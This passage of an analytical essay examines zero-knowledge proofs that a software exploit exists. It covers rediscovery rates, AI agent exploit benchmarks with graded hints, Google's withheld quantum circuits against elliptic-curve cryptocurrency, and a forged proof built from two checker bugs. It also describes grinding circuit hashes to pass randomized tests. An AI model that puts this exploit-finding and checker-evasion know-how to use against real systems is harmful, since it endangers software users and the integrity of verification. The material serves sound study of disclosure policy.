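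Ozment also suggests that searchers converge because they use similar tools, because the security-critical part of a program may be small, and because the discovery of a new type of vulnerability or a new kind of target leads others to look for more of the same. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. That looks like an attention hazard, although nobody can say how many of the 22 they would have found anyway.

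Two more studies followed in 2017, and they disagreed. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of them for serious flaws, and counted how many had reports from at least two different parties:

| Software | Records | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
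| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most of the duplicates arrived quickly. For Android, the rate had reached 13.9% after one month and 20.2% after three.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found a much lower figure. On average, 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in its data were found and made public by someone else within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to differences in the two studies' data and questions. RAND used 207 vulnerabilities from a private research group, chosen to resemble what a government might stockpile, and had full dates for only about 127. It measured how often vulnerabilities known to this group were later discovered and made public by others. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same bug to a vendor, a count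 that includes many flaws no government would keep.

Herr and colleagues also had to correct their own numbers. The first version of their paper relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels, some of which came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. Removing these lowered the Chrome rate by about three percentage points. They had also suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown vulnerabilities detected in attacks each year might be rediscoveries of ones the US government kept secret. They dropped this calculation from the revised version.

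Other errors make the rediscovery rate look too low. Heartbleed sat in OpenSSL's code for years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the OpenSSL row omits this rediscovery. Neither study can count attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret. The rate also varies with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues figures that show duplicates for 16.9% of the most severe bugs and 28.1% of the next tier.

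Herr and colleagues list another limitation, which is closer to the effect of a proof. They point out that anyone who had followed the researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich for a few months would have concluded that Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine had more vulnerabilities to find. Somebody who then found one wouldn't have done so independently. This contaminates the data for a study of rediscovery, but it is the effect one would expect a public proof to have, and none of these studies measures its size.

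Ablon, Herr and colleagues later presented the two teams' results together in the slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which give two possible explanations for low rediscovery rates. Vulnerabilities may be so dense that people rarely find the same one, or they may be hard to find. Under either explanation, announcing only that a flaw exists would give little help. If flaws are dense, attackers already know that the program has some, and if flaws are hard to find, λ may be too low to make a search worthwhile even when the attacker is certain that one exists.

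RAND's figure of 5.76% a year is equivalent to about 0.00016 a day, roughly 120 times lower than the λ of 0.02 in the first example. If a dedicated searcher did no better than this, a search costing $1,000 a day would be justified only for a flaw worth more than $6 million, even after a proof. But a proof gives people a reason to look at that particular code, and RAND's figure averages over people who mostly had no such reason.

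### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The best-known flaw to be announced without its details is one that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He worked in secret with the major vendors, who released patches together on 8 July 2008. Kaminsky told the public that the flaw existed and was serious, but he planned to explain it only at a conference in August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then, to give people time to install the patches.

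The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July, the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was essentially right. Later that day, the security company Matasano, which already had the full explanation, briefly posted it, and working exploits were public within days.

Matasano had the explanation because Kaminsky had privately described the flaw to a few experts who doubted it was new, including one at Matasano. A zero-knowledge proof might have convinced them without giving them anything to leak. It would not have stopped Dullien, who needed to know only that a flaw existed and roughly where.

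The case shows how quickly experts can fill in the details once they know that a flaw exists, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Dullien also knew the protocol and the general effect of the flaw, and the patches were public, so anyone could see which behaviour the vendors had changed. A prover who publishes before there is a patch discloses less than Kaminsky did. But most DNS users had a fix available when the details came out, and users of an unpatched program would not.

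### Tests with graded hints

Researchers can have AI agents repeat a search with different amounts of information, which would be hard to do with human experts. Three groups have built benchmarks that do this.

CyberGym, from Wang and colleagues, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. At level 0, it receives only the source code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch.

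*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can exploit 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. The agent has to achieve one of eight goals, such as reading a secret table in the database. Depending on the setting, it receives either no information about the vulnerability or the description from the US government's public database.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, includes web tasks with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications. At level 0, the agent receives only the application's address and has to find as many vulnerabilities as it can. At level 1, it is also told which pages are vulnerable, and at level 2, the type of vulnerability on each.

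| Test | Agent | Success without a hint | Success with a hint | What the hint contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | Description, including the approximate location |
| CyberGym, newer flaws only | GPT-4.1 | 5 of 142 | 8 of 142 | The same |
| CVE-Bench | Best of three | 10.0% | 12.5% | Public description of the flaw |
| AgentCyberRange, web tasks | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | More concrete details, such as the vulnerable page |

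All of these hints reveal more than the fact that a flaw exists. CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but Wang and colleagues removed any vulnerability whose description didn't say enough about its approximate location and cause. In one example, the description names the vulnerable function, and the agent begins by searching the source code for that name. A description like that discloses far more than a careful prover would. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses ten CyberGym tasks to test models that people can run on their own computers. It provides the description in every run, so it can't separate the effect of knowing that a flaw exists from the effect of these details either.

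Agents that receive no hint still know to look for a vulnerability, because Zhu and colleagues ask them to exploit the application's vulnerability in both settings. The researchers also choose the task and set the budget, so an agent doesn't decide whether to start or when to give up to save its own money. In the search model, these tests hold p close to 1 and measure how much a hint raises λ.

To isolate the effect of knowing that a flaw exists, an experimenter would need to mix vulnerable programs with clean ones and charge searchers for their time. Half the searchers would see a proof for each vulnerable program, while the other half would know only the proportion of programs that are vulnerable. The effect of the proof would be the difference between the two groups in how often they started searching, how long they persisted and how many flaws they found.

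Existing tests provide more evidence about how much the conditions in a statement help. Liu and colleagues found that naming the vulnerable page raised AI agents' success rate by up to 21.8 percentage points. The agents failed mostly because they never reached that page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two steps from the starting address but only 11% of those six steps away. A prover should therefore be especially reluctant to disclose where the exploit's input enters, at least for web applications.

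The CVE-Bench result is weaker evidence. The figures in the table, from *CyberEvolver* (2026), correspond to four and five successes out of 40, so the description helped with only one extra vulnerability. When the agents had one attempt per task, they did slightly better without the description, at 8.0% against 7.0%. *CyberEvolver* itself uses a later version of the benchmark because an audit found problems with the original evaluation. CyberGym's result for newer flaws also rests on a difference of three successes, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues separated out these 142 flaws because they became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't have read about them.

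Repeated runs of an agent give some indirect evidence on whether persistence helps. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 without hints found an average of 16.1% of the 110 web vulnerabilities per run, but three runs together found 31 of them, or 28.2%. Only 17 of those 31 turned up in more than one run. An attacker who doesn't know whether an application has a flaw might reasonably stop after one run finds nothing, but one who has seen a proof that a flaw exists has good reason to try a second and a third. These results suggest that the extra runs would sometimes succeed.

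### When many people search with the same models

If everybody uses similar AI models, they may start finding the same flaws, whether or not anyone publishes a proof. Open-source maintainers discussed this in April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software. One participant was tempted to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model. Another, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed and wrote that people should treat such flaws as "already publicly known". Lang, who works on the cryptography in Red Hat's version of Linux, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues to Red Hat within the embargo, the period in which those told of a flaw keep it secret.

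Lang's first-hand account is valuable evidence that duplicates occur, but it includes no numbers, so we can't tell whether the rate exceeds the 10.8% to 21.9% that Herr and colleagues found for browsers and Android. The account also concerns flaws that nobody had announced.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that Bachmeyer's rule was too strong for the models of 2025. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, without vulnerability descriptions. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. Both models found 4 of the 25 distinct vulnerabilities, or 16%. Even when four agent programs all used GPT-4.1, together they solved nearly twice as many CyberGym tasks as the best one did alone.

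The overlap looks different as a share of the weaker model's findings, because GPT-5 also found 4 of GPT-4.1's 7 flaws. The numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that a stronger model would find much of what a weaker one can. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of vulnerabilities. Anyone with a newer model may now be able to find a flaw that an older model found, but a flaw that only the strongest model can find may stay private until others catch up.

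AI also makes searching cheaper, which changes how much a proof helps. Wang and colleagues spent about $2 on each CyberGym task. Suppose the daily cost in the original search model falls from $1,000 to $100 and everything else stays the same. The threshold for searching then drops from 0.25 to 0.025. The attacker with p = 0.1, who wouldn't have searched at the higher cost, now searches for up to 73 days without any proof. If a flaw exists, this attacker has a 77% chance of finding it. A proof raises that chance to 100%, compared with an increase from zero to 100% at the higher cost.

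Announcing a flaw does less harm when searches are cheap, mainly because the flaw was less likely to stay secret even without the announcement. But an attacker with thousands of possible targets and a limited budget still has to choose which ones to search again after a first search finds nothing, and proof that a program has a flaw is a strong reason to choose that program.

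## What happened when Google published proofs instead of its attack circuits?

On 31 March 2026, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. It published zero-knowledge proofs that its attack designs exist, but kept the designs secret. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that earlier researchers seem to have tried such proofs only on flaws that were already public. Google's proofs concerned a new attack, so the case provides evidence, with dates, of how long a secret lasts after its holder proves that it exists.

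The target here is a mathematical algorithm, and the exploit is a *quantum circuit*, a fixed list of operations for a quantum computer. Nobody has yet built a machine large enough to run it.

### How the attack works

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, where only remainders after division by a large prime p count. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve called secp256k1, whose p is slightly below 2²⁵⁶. Two points on the curve have a sum, which is a third point. To add A to R, one first computes a slope

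λ = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A)

and then the coordinates of the sum, x′ = λ² − x_R − x_A and y′ = λ(x_A − x′) − y_A.

A private key is a secret number k. The matching public key is the point P = kG, a fixed point G added to itself k times. Shortcuts such as repeated doubling make P easy to compute from k. Recovering k from P takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the standard methods for ordinary computers, which is far too many to be practical. Anyone who recovered k could sign transactions as the owner and take the coins.

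Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, can recover k on a quantum computer. The machine holds two numbers u and v in a *superposition*, a state that combines all their possible values, and computes uG + vP. Because P = kG, the result equals (u + kv)G, so it stays the same whenever v goes up by 1 and u goes down by k. Measuring right away would return only one value at random, so the machine first applies a Fourier transform, which brings out the repeating pattern. The measurement then gives numbers from which an ordinary computer can calculate k.

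Nearly all the work goes into computing uG + vP, which takes a long series of point additions. Google had found a circuit that does a single addition with fewer resources, measured in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A *logical qubit* is a reliable quantum bit made from hundreds of error-prone physical ones, so their number largely determines how big a machine the attack needs. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates are slow on an error-corrected machine, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

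### What Google proved

Google proved one statement about a circuit that saves qubits and another about a circuit that saves gates:

| | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, at most | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, at most | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Operations of all kinds, at most | 17 million | 17 million |
| Test inputs, all correct | 9,024 | 9,024 |
| Announced cost of the whole attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

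The proofs cover one point addition, and simple arithmetic gives the cost of the whole attack. The circuit reads u and v in blocks, or *windows*, of 16 bits, which would take 2 × 256/16 = 32 additions, but known shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 also looks up precomputed points three times, at 2¹⁶ Toffoli gates a time. With the low-qubit circuit, the attack therefore needs about

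28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

Toffoli gates, plus 16 qubits to hold the window. Both totals are within the announced limits.

Earlier designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. The one with the fewest qubits needed about 1,100, but it used more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another cut the gates to about 200 million, the lowest count, but needed more than twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could use their circuits to find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

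To produce the proofs, Google wrote a guest program for the SP1 zkVM that reads the secret circuit and publishes its hash. The guest simulates the circuit on the 9,024 test inputs, checks every answer, counts the qubits and gates, and fails if the circuit breaks any of the limits. An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but it can simulate Google's because they belong to a restricted class, which Google calls *kickmix* circuits. These never build up the complicated quantum states that make simulation hard.

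The guest derives the test inputs from the circuit with a hash function, so Google could not simply pick inputs that its circuit got right. Any change to the circuit also changes the test inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The test can miss a much lower error rate, but that hardly matters, because Shor's algorithm still usually works if the circuit makes an occasional mistake.

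SP1's ordinary proofs are not zero-knowledge, so Google wrapped them in Groth16 proofs, which are. Because Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof, as Babbush and colleagues point out.

### Why Google kept the circuits secret

Google's quantum researchers had published their earlier attack circuits in full, including those for RSA, another widely used cryptographic system. Craig Gidney, who found the new improvement around mid-2025, expected to do the same. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he describes the proofs as a compromise after people questioned whether publishing was wise. Quantum computers might arrive before some companies, especially hardware makers, had replaced their cryptography, and the details could then help attackers more than defenders. Gidney puts the chance of such machines arriving within years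 at between 10% and 50%.

Babbush and colleagues argue that the resources needed for an attack had to be public. If people overestimate them, they may put off replacing the cryptography, which takes years but can be done without knowing the circuits. Publishing the figures without evidence would also have been risky. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if false. A proof would let sceptics check the claim while the circuits stayed private.

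Babbush and Neven (2026) report in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had engaged with the US government before publishing, and they urge other research teams to do the same. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher, attributed Google's decision to withhold its attack circuits to an abundance of caution. Babbush and colleagues mention that he had recently wavered between advocating total secrecy and full openness.

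Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that their statement leaks two facts about the circuits. The circuits do the addition with classical reversible logic, applied to a superposition, and the attack uses windows. The researchers considered this harmless because all earlier attacks on elliptic curves had used the first technique and all recent ones had used the second.

### The forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a circuit better than both of Google's. The supposed circuit used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Point addition is impossible without Toffoli gates, but the proof passed Google's verification. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the researcher Keegan Ryan made the forgery by exploiting two bugs in the guest program.

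The first bug let Ryan hide gates from the count. The guest read the secret circuit without checking that it was well formed, probably to save computation. Every operation in the circuit has a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. The compiled guest used this number to look up which counter to increase in one table, and then what to do in a second table. Ryan used a number so large that the first lookup ran past the end of its table and landed in the second. The guest then carried out the Toffoli gate without counting it.

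The guest also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. If the same qubit q fills all three positions of a Toffoli gate, the result is q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0, so the gate erases the qubit. Real quantum gates can't do that because they have to be reversible. Much of the difficulty of designing quantum circuits comes from clearing up intermediate results without erasing them. Ryan could now build the addition from ordinary logic instead.

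The first working forgery needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's low-qubit circuit. Ryan reduced the qubit count by storing the numbers that shrink during the division in the same space as those that grow, an idea John Proos and Christof Zalka had published in 2003. The final circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

Google repaired the guest, and its claims about the circuits stood. The 17 April version of its paper lists a different identifier for the compiled guest than the one on the forged proof, so readers can tell the two guests apart. Google also changed how it hashed the circuits, so their hashes changed. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits themselves are identical and that anyone can still check the old hashes with the earlier code.

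The forgery exploited bugs in Google's guest program, not in the zero-knowledge mathematics. SP1 correctly proved that the guest had run on some secret input and accepted it, but the guest would also accept a fake. For the first two and a half weeks, then, anyone who believed the gate counts was in effect relying on Google's reputation. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published well-documented code for the guest. A proof about ordinary software could fail in the same way if an emulator mishandled the secret input and reported a crash that the real program would never have.

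### An outsider matches the circuits

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published two circuits with almost the same costs as Google's, along with the code to build them. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2^21.36 (2.7 million) |
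| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2^21.19 (2.4 million) |
| Google, low-gate | 1,425 | 2^21.00 (2.1 million) |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 2^20.83 (1.9 million) |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and, by these figures, about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. They gave the right answer on 10,000 random inputs, a test similar to the one Google used.

The division in the slope λ is the most computationally demanding part of point addition. Earlier circuits divided with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts and halves two numbers until they reach 1 and 0. They carried two extra numbers throughout to build up the answer. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the basic algorithm without these extra numbers and records each decision, such as whether to subtract or swap. It then replays the record on another number to multiply or divide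 it as required. The original numbers shrink as the algorithm runs, so the record can use the space they free.

This record-and-replay method came from Google. Tanuj Khattar, Gidney, Babbush and others described it in October 2025 in *Verifiable quantum advantage via optimized DQI circuits*, a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm. They used it on polynomials, and Schrottenloher adapted it to whole numbers. Gidney confirms that Google's secret circuits rely on the same key ideas, although the details differ. He writes that he and his colleagues knew all along that anyone could work out the circuits by reading their earlier papers and putting "two and two together".

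Gidney's phrase makes the job sound easier than it was. With the new division method alone, Schrottenloher matched Google's qubit count but not its gate count. To save gates, Schrottenloher compared only the first 40 to 50 bits of each number and used the fact that secp256k1's prime is very close to a power of two. Without the shortcut for that prime, the low-qubit circuit needs about 3.6 million Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher believed some of these savings were new.

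### Where the clues came from

The proved statements, the text around them and Google's earlier paper each gave a specialist something different to work with:

| Source | Clue | What a specialist could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Proved statement | At most 1,175 qubits | How much space the division can take |
| Both statements together | 250 more qubits save 600,000 gates | The faster circuit has room for about one more 256-bit number |
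| Google's accompanying text | Space of about 4.5 qubits per bit of p | The method also works for other sizes of curve |
| Google's accompanying text | 16-bit windows and three lookups per addition | The overall structure is standard, so the new idea is inside the point addition |
| Google's earlier paper | Record-and-replay division | The method itself |

The qubit limit revealed how little working space Google's circuit had. A point consists of two 256-bit numbers and so takes up 512 qubits. That leaves 663 of the 1,175, enough for 2.59 more 256-bit numbers. Ryan had to fit the division into this space to beat Google's figure, and managed it in the space of 2.55 numbers by breaking the rules of quantum computing. Trail of Bits noted that earlier reversible methods needed about 512 additional qubits to keep track of the steps, so Google must have found a way to avoid that. By mid-April,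 anyone who read the Trail of Bits post knew which problem the secret circuit had to solve.

Publishing two statements also revealed a trade-off that a single statement would not have shown. The low-gate circuit uses 250 more qubits than the low-qubit one, nearly the length of one 256-bit number. Schrottenloher explains that a well-known method of addition saves gates but needs about that much extra workspace, and that this accounts for the difference between the two circuits in each pair. Schrottenloher doesn't say whether the pattern helped in designing the circuits or only became clear afterwards.

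Schrottenloher says that the high-level structure was explicit in Google's paper. Babbush and colleagues defended these details as common ingredients of the field, which is fair for each one separately. But from all of them together, specialists could tell that the rest of the attack was ordinary, and so knew to look at the arithmetic inside the point addition. They would still have needed a better way to divide, which the October 2025 paper describes but the proved numbers do not.

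### The ECDSA.Fail contest

On 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher's paper, the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened a public contest to find the circuit with the smallest product of qubit count and Toffoli gate count. Eigen Labs built the contest on software Google had released, which could check other people's circuits and calculate the resources they needed, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). More than 100 people took part, most of them using AI agents to propose and test changes, and every accepted circuit was made public for others to improve.

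Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report the results in September:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, low-gate | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Contest's best after 26 July | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

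Other contestants focused on using fewer qubits. They had got down to 825 by 26 July and later reached 813, but the 825-qubit circuit needed 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported an 893-qubit circuit that stayed within Google's limit on Toffoli gates.

The contest's circuits solve a slightly easier problem than Google's. They treat one of the two points as an ordinary known number, whereas the windowed attack selects it in superposition. Long and colleagues adapted the best July circuit to the harder problem, which raised its requirements to 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Both figures are still lower than those for either of Google's circuits, though Long and colleagues caution that the two groups count resources differently and that nobody has yet assembled the whole attack.

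Contestants also found a way to pass the test with a circuit that sometimes fails. The best July circuit was wrong on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. A circuit with that error rate has only about a one in 34 million chance of getting all 9,024 random test inputs right. But the circuit's hash determines its test inputs, and adding operations that cancel out changes the hash without changing what the circuit does. Contestants could try one such variation after another until the circuit passed. This doesn't undermine Google's claim, which allows an error rate of up to 1%.

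### How long did the secret last?

Press accounts and the dated papers disagree about how long Google's algorithm stayed secret. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* column, that it was "for only a few days". But Schrottenloher's paper came out 62 days after Google's announcement, and Gidney, who knew the secret circuits, calls it the first work to match them.

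None of the other dates fits "a few days" either. Ryan's forgery came 17 days after the announcement, and it exposed a flaw in the checker but did not reveal the circuits. Schrottenloher's paper came only two days after the contest started, but by then the proofs had been public for two months. Google's twentyfold reduction was in physical qubits, but the column also says that experts had expected an attack to need at least 20 times as many logical qubits. An earlier design had already needed only about 1,100 logical qubits.

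Schrottenloher published an equivalent attack rather than Google's own circuits, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker. The two months are an upper limit on how long the secret lasted, because someone may have found the same circuit earlier without disclosing it.

### How much did the proofs contribute?

Google's division method had been in print for more than five months before the announcement, and nobody had published a version for elliptic curves. Somebody published one two months after the announcement. This suggests that the announcement helped, but a single rediscovery is weak evidence. Suppose the announcement made no difference and specialists would have needed seven and a half months on average to make the connection. In the earlier search model, λ is then 1/7.5 per month, and the chance of a rediscovery in any given two months is 1 − e^(−2/7.5), or about 23%, so coincidence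 is a reasonable explanation.

Specialists were also already working on the problem and didn't need a proof to know it was worth their time. Schrottenloher had co-authored the earlier 1,100-qubit design, which keeps a very similar record of its steps. A group led by Han Luo published its own space-saving division method only days after Google's announcement, so it must have started work before then.

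Still, Schrottenloher wrote the paper as an answer to Google's, with the same pair of circuits and a direct comparison of the resources required. Google's figures at least provided a goal and showed that a large improvement was possible on both measures at once. Most plausibly, the announcement brought forward a discovery that somebody would have made fairly soon anyway.

The cryptographic proof probably added little to that effect. Gidney and his colleagues had a long record of similar results, so most specialists would have taken the numbers seriously without it. A proof from an unknown researcher would have made more difference, because readers would have had no other reason to believe the claim.

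The software that came with the proof had a clearer effect. Eigen Labs used it to judge entries in a contest, which Gidney describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper. Within two months, the contest produced better circuits than Google's. It started too late to explain Schrottenloher's result, and in fact relied on it. According to Long and colleagues, no entry used the record-and-replay method until Schrottenloher had published it for elliptic curves. The contestants' AI agents had not applied the method from the October 2025 paper to elliptic curves themselves, even though they knew that a circuit with Google's resource counts existed. But they had had only a few days, so this doesn't show that they would have failed with more time.

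### Should Google have published openly?

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He had enjoyed trying the proofs but considers their benefits negligible, and he had not expected the secret to last the year.

One of Gidney's objections is that refusing to share a solution attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest partly supports this, since it drew in many people from blockchain companies. But an openly published circuit would also have attracted attention, and it would have given those people a better starting point. The objection is a good reason to expect secrets of this kind to be short-lived, but it doesn't show that attackers would learn less from open publication.

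Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. But we would be unlikely to hear about students who made the same mistake and failed. The story also fits this case imperfectly, because the computing resources needed to attack elliptic curves had been falling for years and specialists already expected further improvements. They learned more from the size of the improvement than from its existence.

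Google's case for withholding depends on how much time the secrecy gains. Google aims to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029, so the secret needed to last about three years, but it lasted at most two months. Even the 2029 target may now be too late. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced recent discoveries that affect cryptography in current use. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) identifies the affected systems as those based on elliptic curves.

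The short delay made little difference to attackers, who had no machine on which to run a circuit, or to defenders, who had the resource estimates throughout. To keep the secret for longer, Google would have had to hold back the October 2025 paper as well. Quantum circuits for very different purposes use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups, so an improvement to one circuit tends to improve the others. Gidney calls secrets contagious because keeping one means keeping another. A company that wanted to hide an attack for years might have to stop publishing much of its ordinary research.

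Gidney's remaining objection is that criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He writes that if large quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew an attack that needed far fewer resources. Google's researchers faced less risk in 2026 because nobody could have used a stolen circuit. A thief could use an ordinary software exploit the same day, so its holder lacks that protection.

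## What can vendors and users do without the details?

Google's circuits threatened cryptography that people can replace without seeing the circuits. Most exploits instead target ordinary software, which the vendor has to repair, and a proof that an exploit exists doesn't show the vendor what to repair.

### What a patch requires

A vendor has to know the flaw's location, trigger and cause before writing a patch. In the name-reading program, the location is the loop that copies the name, the trigger is any name longer than 64 bytes, and the cause is the missing length check. The vendor needs the location to know which code to change, and the trigger to reproduce the crash and confirm that the patch prevents it. A vendor who doesn't understand the cause may fix too little. For example, a vendor who had seen only the 200-character name might block names of 200 characters or more, but a 150-character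 name would still overflow the 64-byte space.

A proof of existence hides the trigger because the trigger is the witness. The statement may narrow down the flaw's location, as in the earlier example where it left 15 of a library's 4,000 functions as candidates, but the vendor still has to find and diagnose the flaw.

The prover could offer to test patches by running the exploit against each new build. A failed exploit wouldn't show that the flaw is gone, because the new build may only have moved something in memory that the exploit relied on. The test results would also reveal the flaw's location. Suppose the vendor makes a build in which half of the functions halt safely on any out-of-bounds write. If the exploit still works, the flaw is in the other half. Since 2¹² is 4,096, about 12 such builds are enough to pick out one function from 4,000, so a prover willing to test that many would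 have little reason not to send a report instead.

### What the vendor can still do

A vendor who believes the proof can at least prioritize the problem and assign people to search the code. The vendor has some advantages over an attacker, including the source, the test suite and the records of old bugs, and may be able to ask whoever wrote the code. Any clue in the statement helps the vendor as much as it helps an attacker. A vendor with 15 candidate functions can add strict length checks to all of them without identifying the flawed one. Compilers can insert similar checks throughout a program, although this slows the program and an attacker may still be able to crash it.

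Switching off a feature is quicker, but someone has to know which feature to switch off. In 2014, OpenSSL's maintainers told users who couldn't install the Heartbleed patch right away to rebuild the library without heartbeats. A user who had seen only Cuéllar and colleagues' statement about leaked passwords would have had no particular reason to disable heartbeats.

Operators can also monitor their systems, but only for the exploit's effects. Attackers who are still refining an exploit often crash the target, so unexplained crashes deserve more attention after a proof appears. Watching for crashes would not have caught Heartbleed, which did not crash servers or leave a trace in their ordinary logs.

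If the vendor warns its users, they can disconnect the program from the internet, let only people they trust use it, or replace it with a competing product. Replacing the program removes the flaw even if users don't know where it is. This may take an afternoon for a small image library and years for the software that runs a hospital, and the new product will have its own flaws.

### The race to find the flaw

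When a proof is public, the vendor and the attackers start searching at the same time. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the vendor finds the flaw at a rate of 0.1 per day and that each of ten attackers finds it at 0.02 per day. The attackers' combined rate is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If everyone searches independently at a constant rate, each side's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, so the vendor wins with probability

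0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3.

The first discovery comes after 1/0.3, or about 3.3 days on average.

Finding the flaw first protects no one until the vendor has written and tested a patch and users have installed it. If this takes d days, attackers must also fail to find the flaw in that time, which multiplies the vendor's chance of success by e^(−0.2d). For d = 14, the factor is about 0.06, so a 33% chance of finding the flaw first becomes a 2% chance that users install the patch before any attacker finds the flaw.

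The result depends heavily on who has the source code and who has good AI tools:

| Illustrative case | Vendor's rate per day | Attackers' combined rate | Vendor finds the flaw first | Users are patched first (14 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 2% |
| The proof attracts only two attackers | 0.1 | 0.04 | 71% | 41% |
| Attackers lack the source and search at a quarter of the speed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 33% |
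| Only the vendor has AI that searches ten times faster | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 5% |
| Everyone has that AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% | Practically 0% |

If AI speeds up everybody's search equally, the vendor's chance of being first stays at one in three. But users don't install patches any faster, so the 14 days become far more dangerous. Even a vendor who found the flaw the moment the proof appeared would protect its users in time in only 6% of cases at the attackers' original speed. Slowing the attackers down helps much more. Keeping source code secret may do that, although AI that reads compiled programs well would reduce the advantage.

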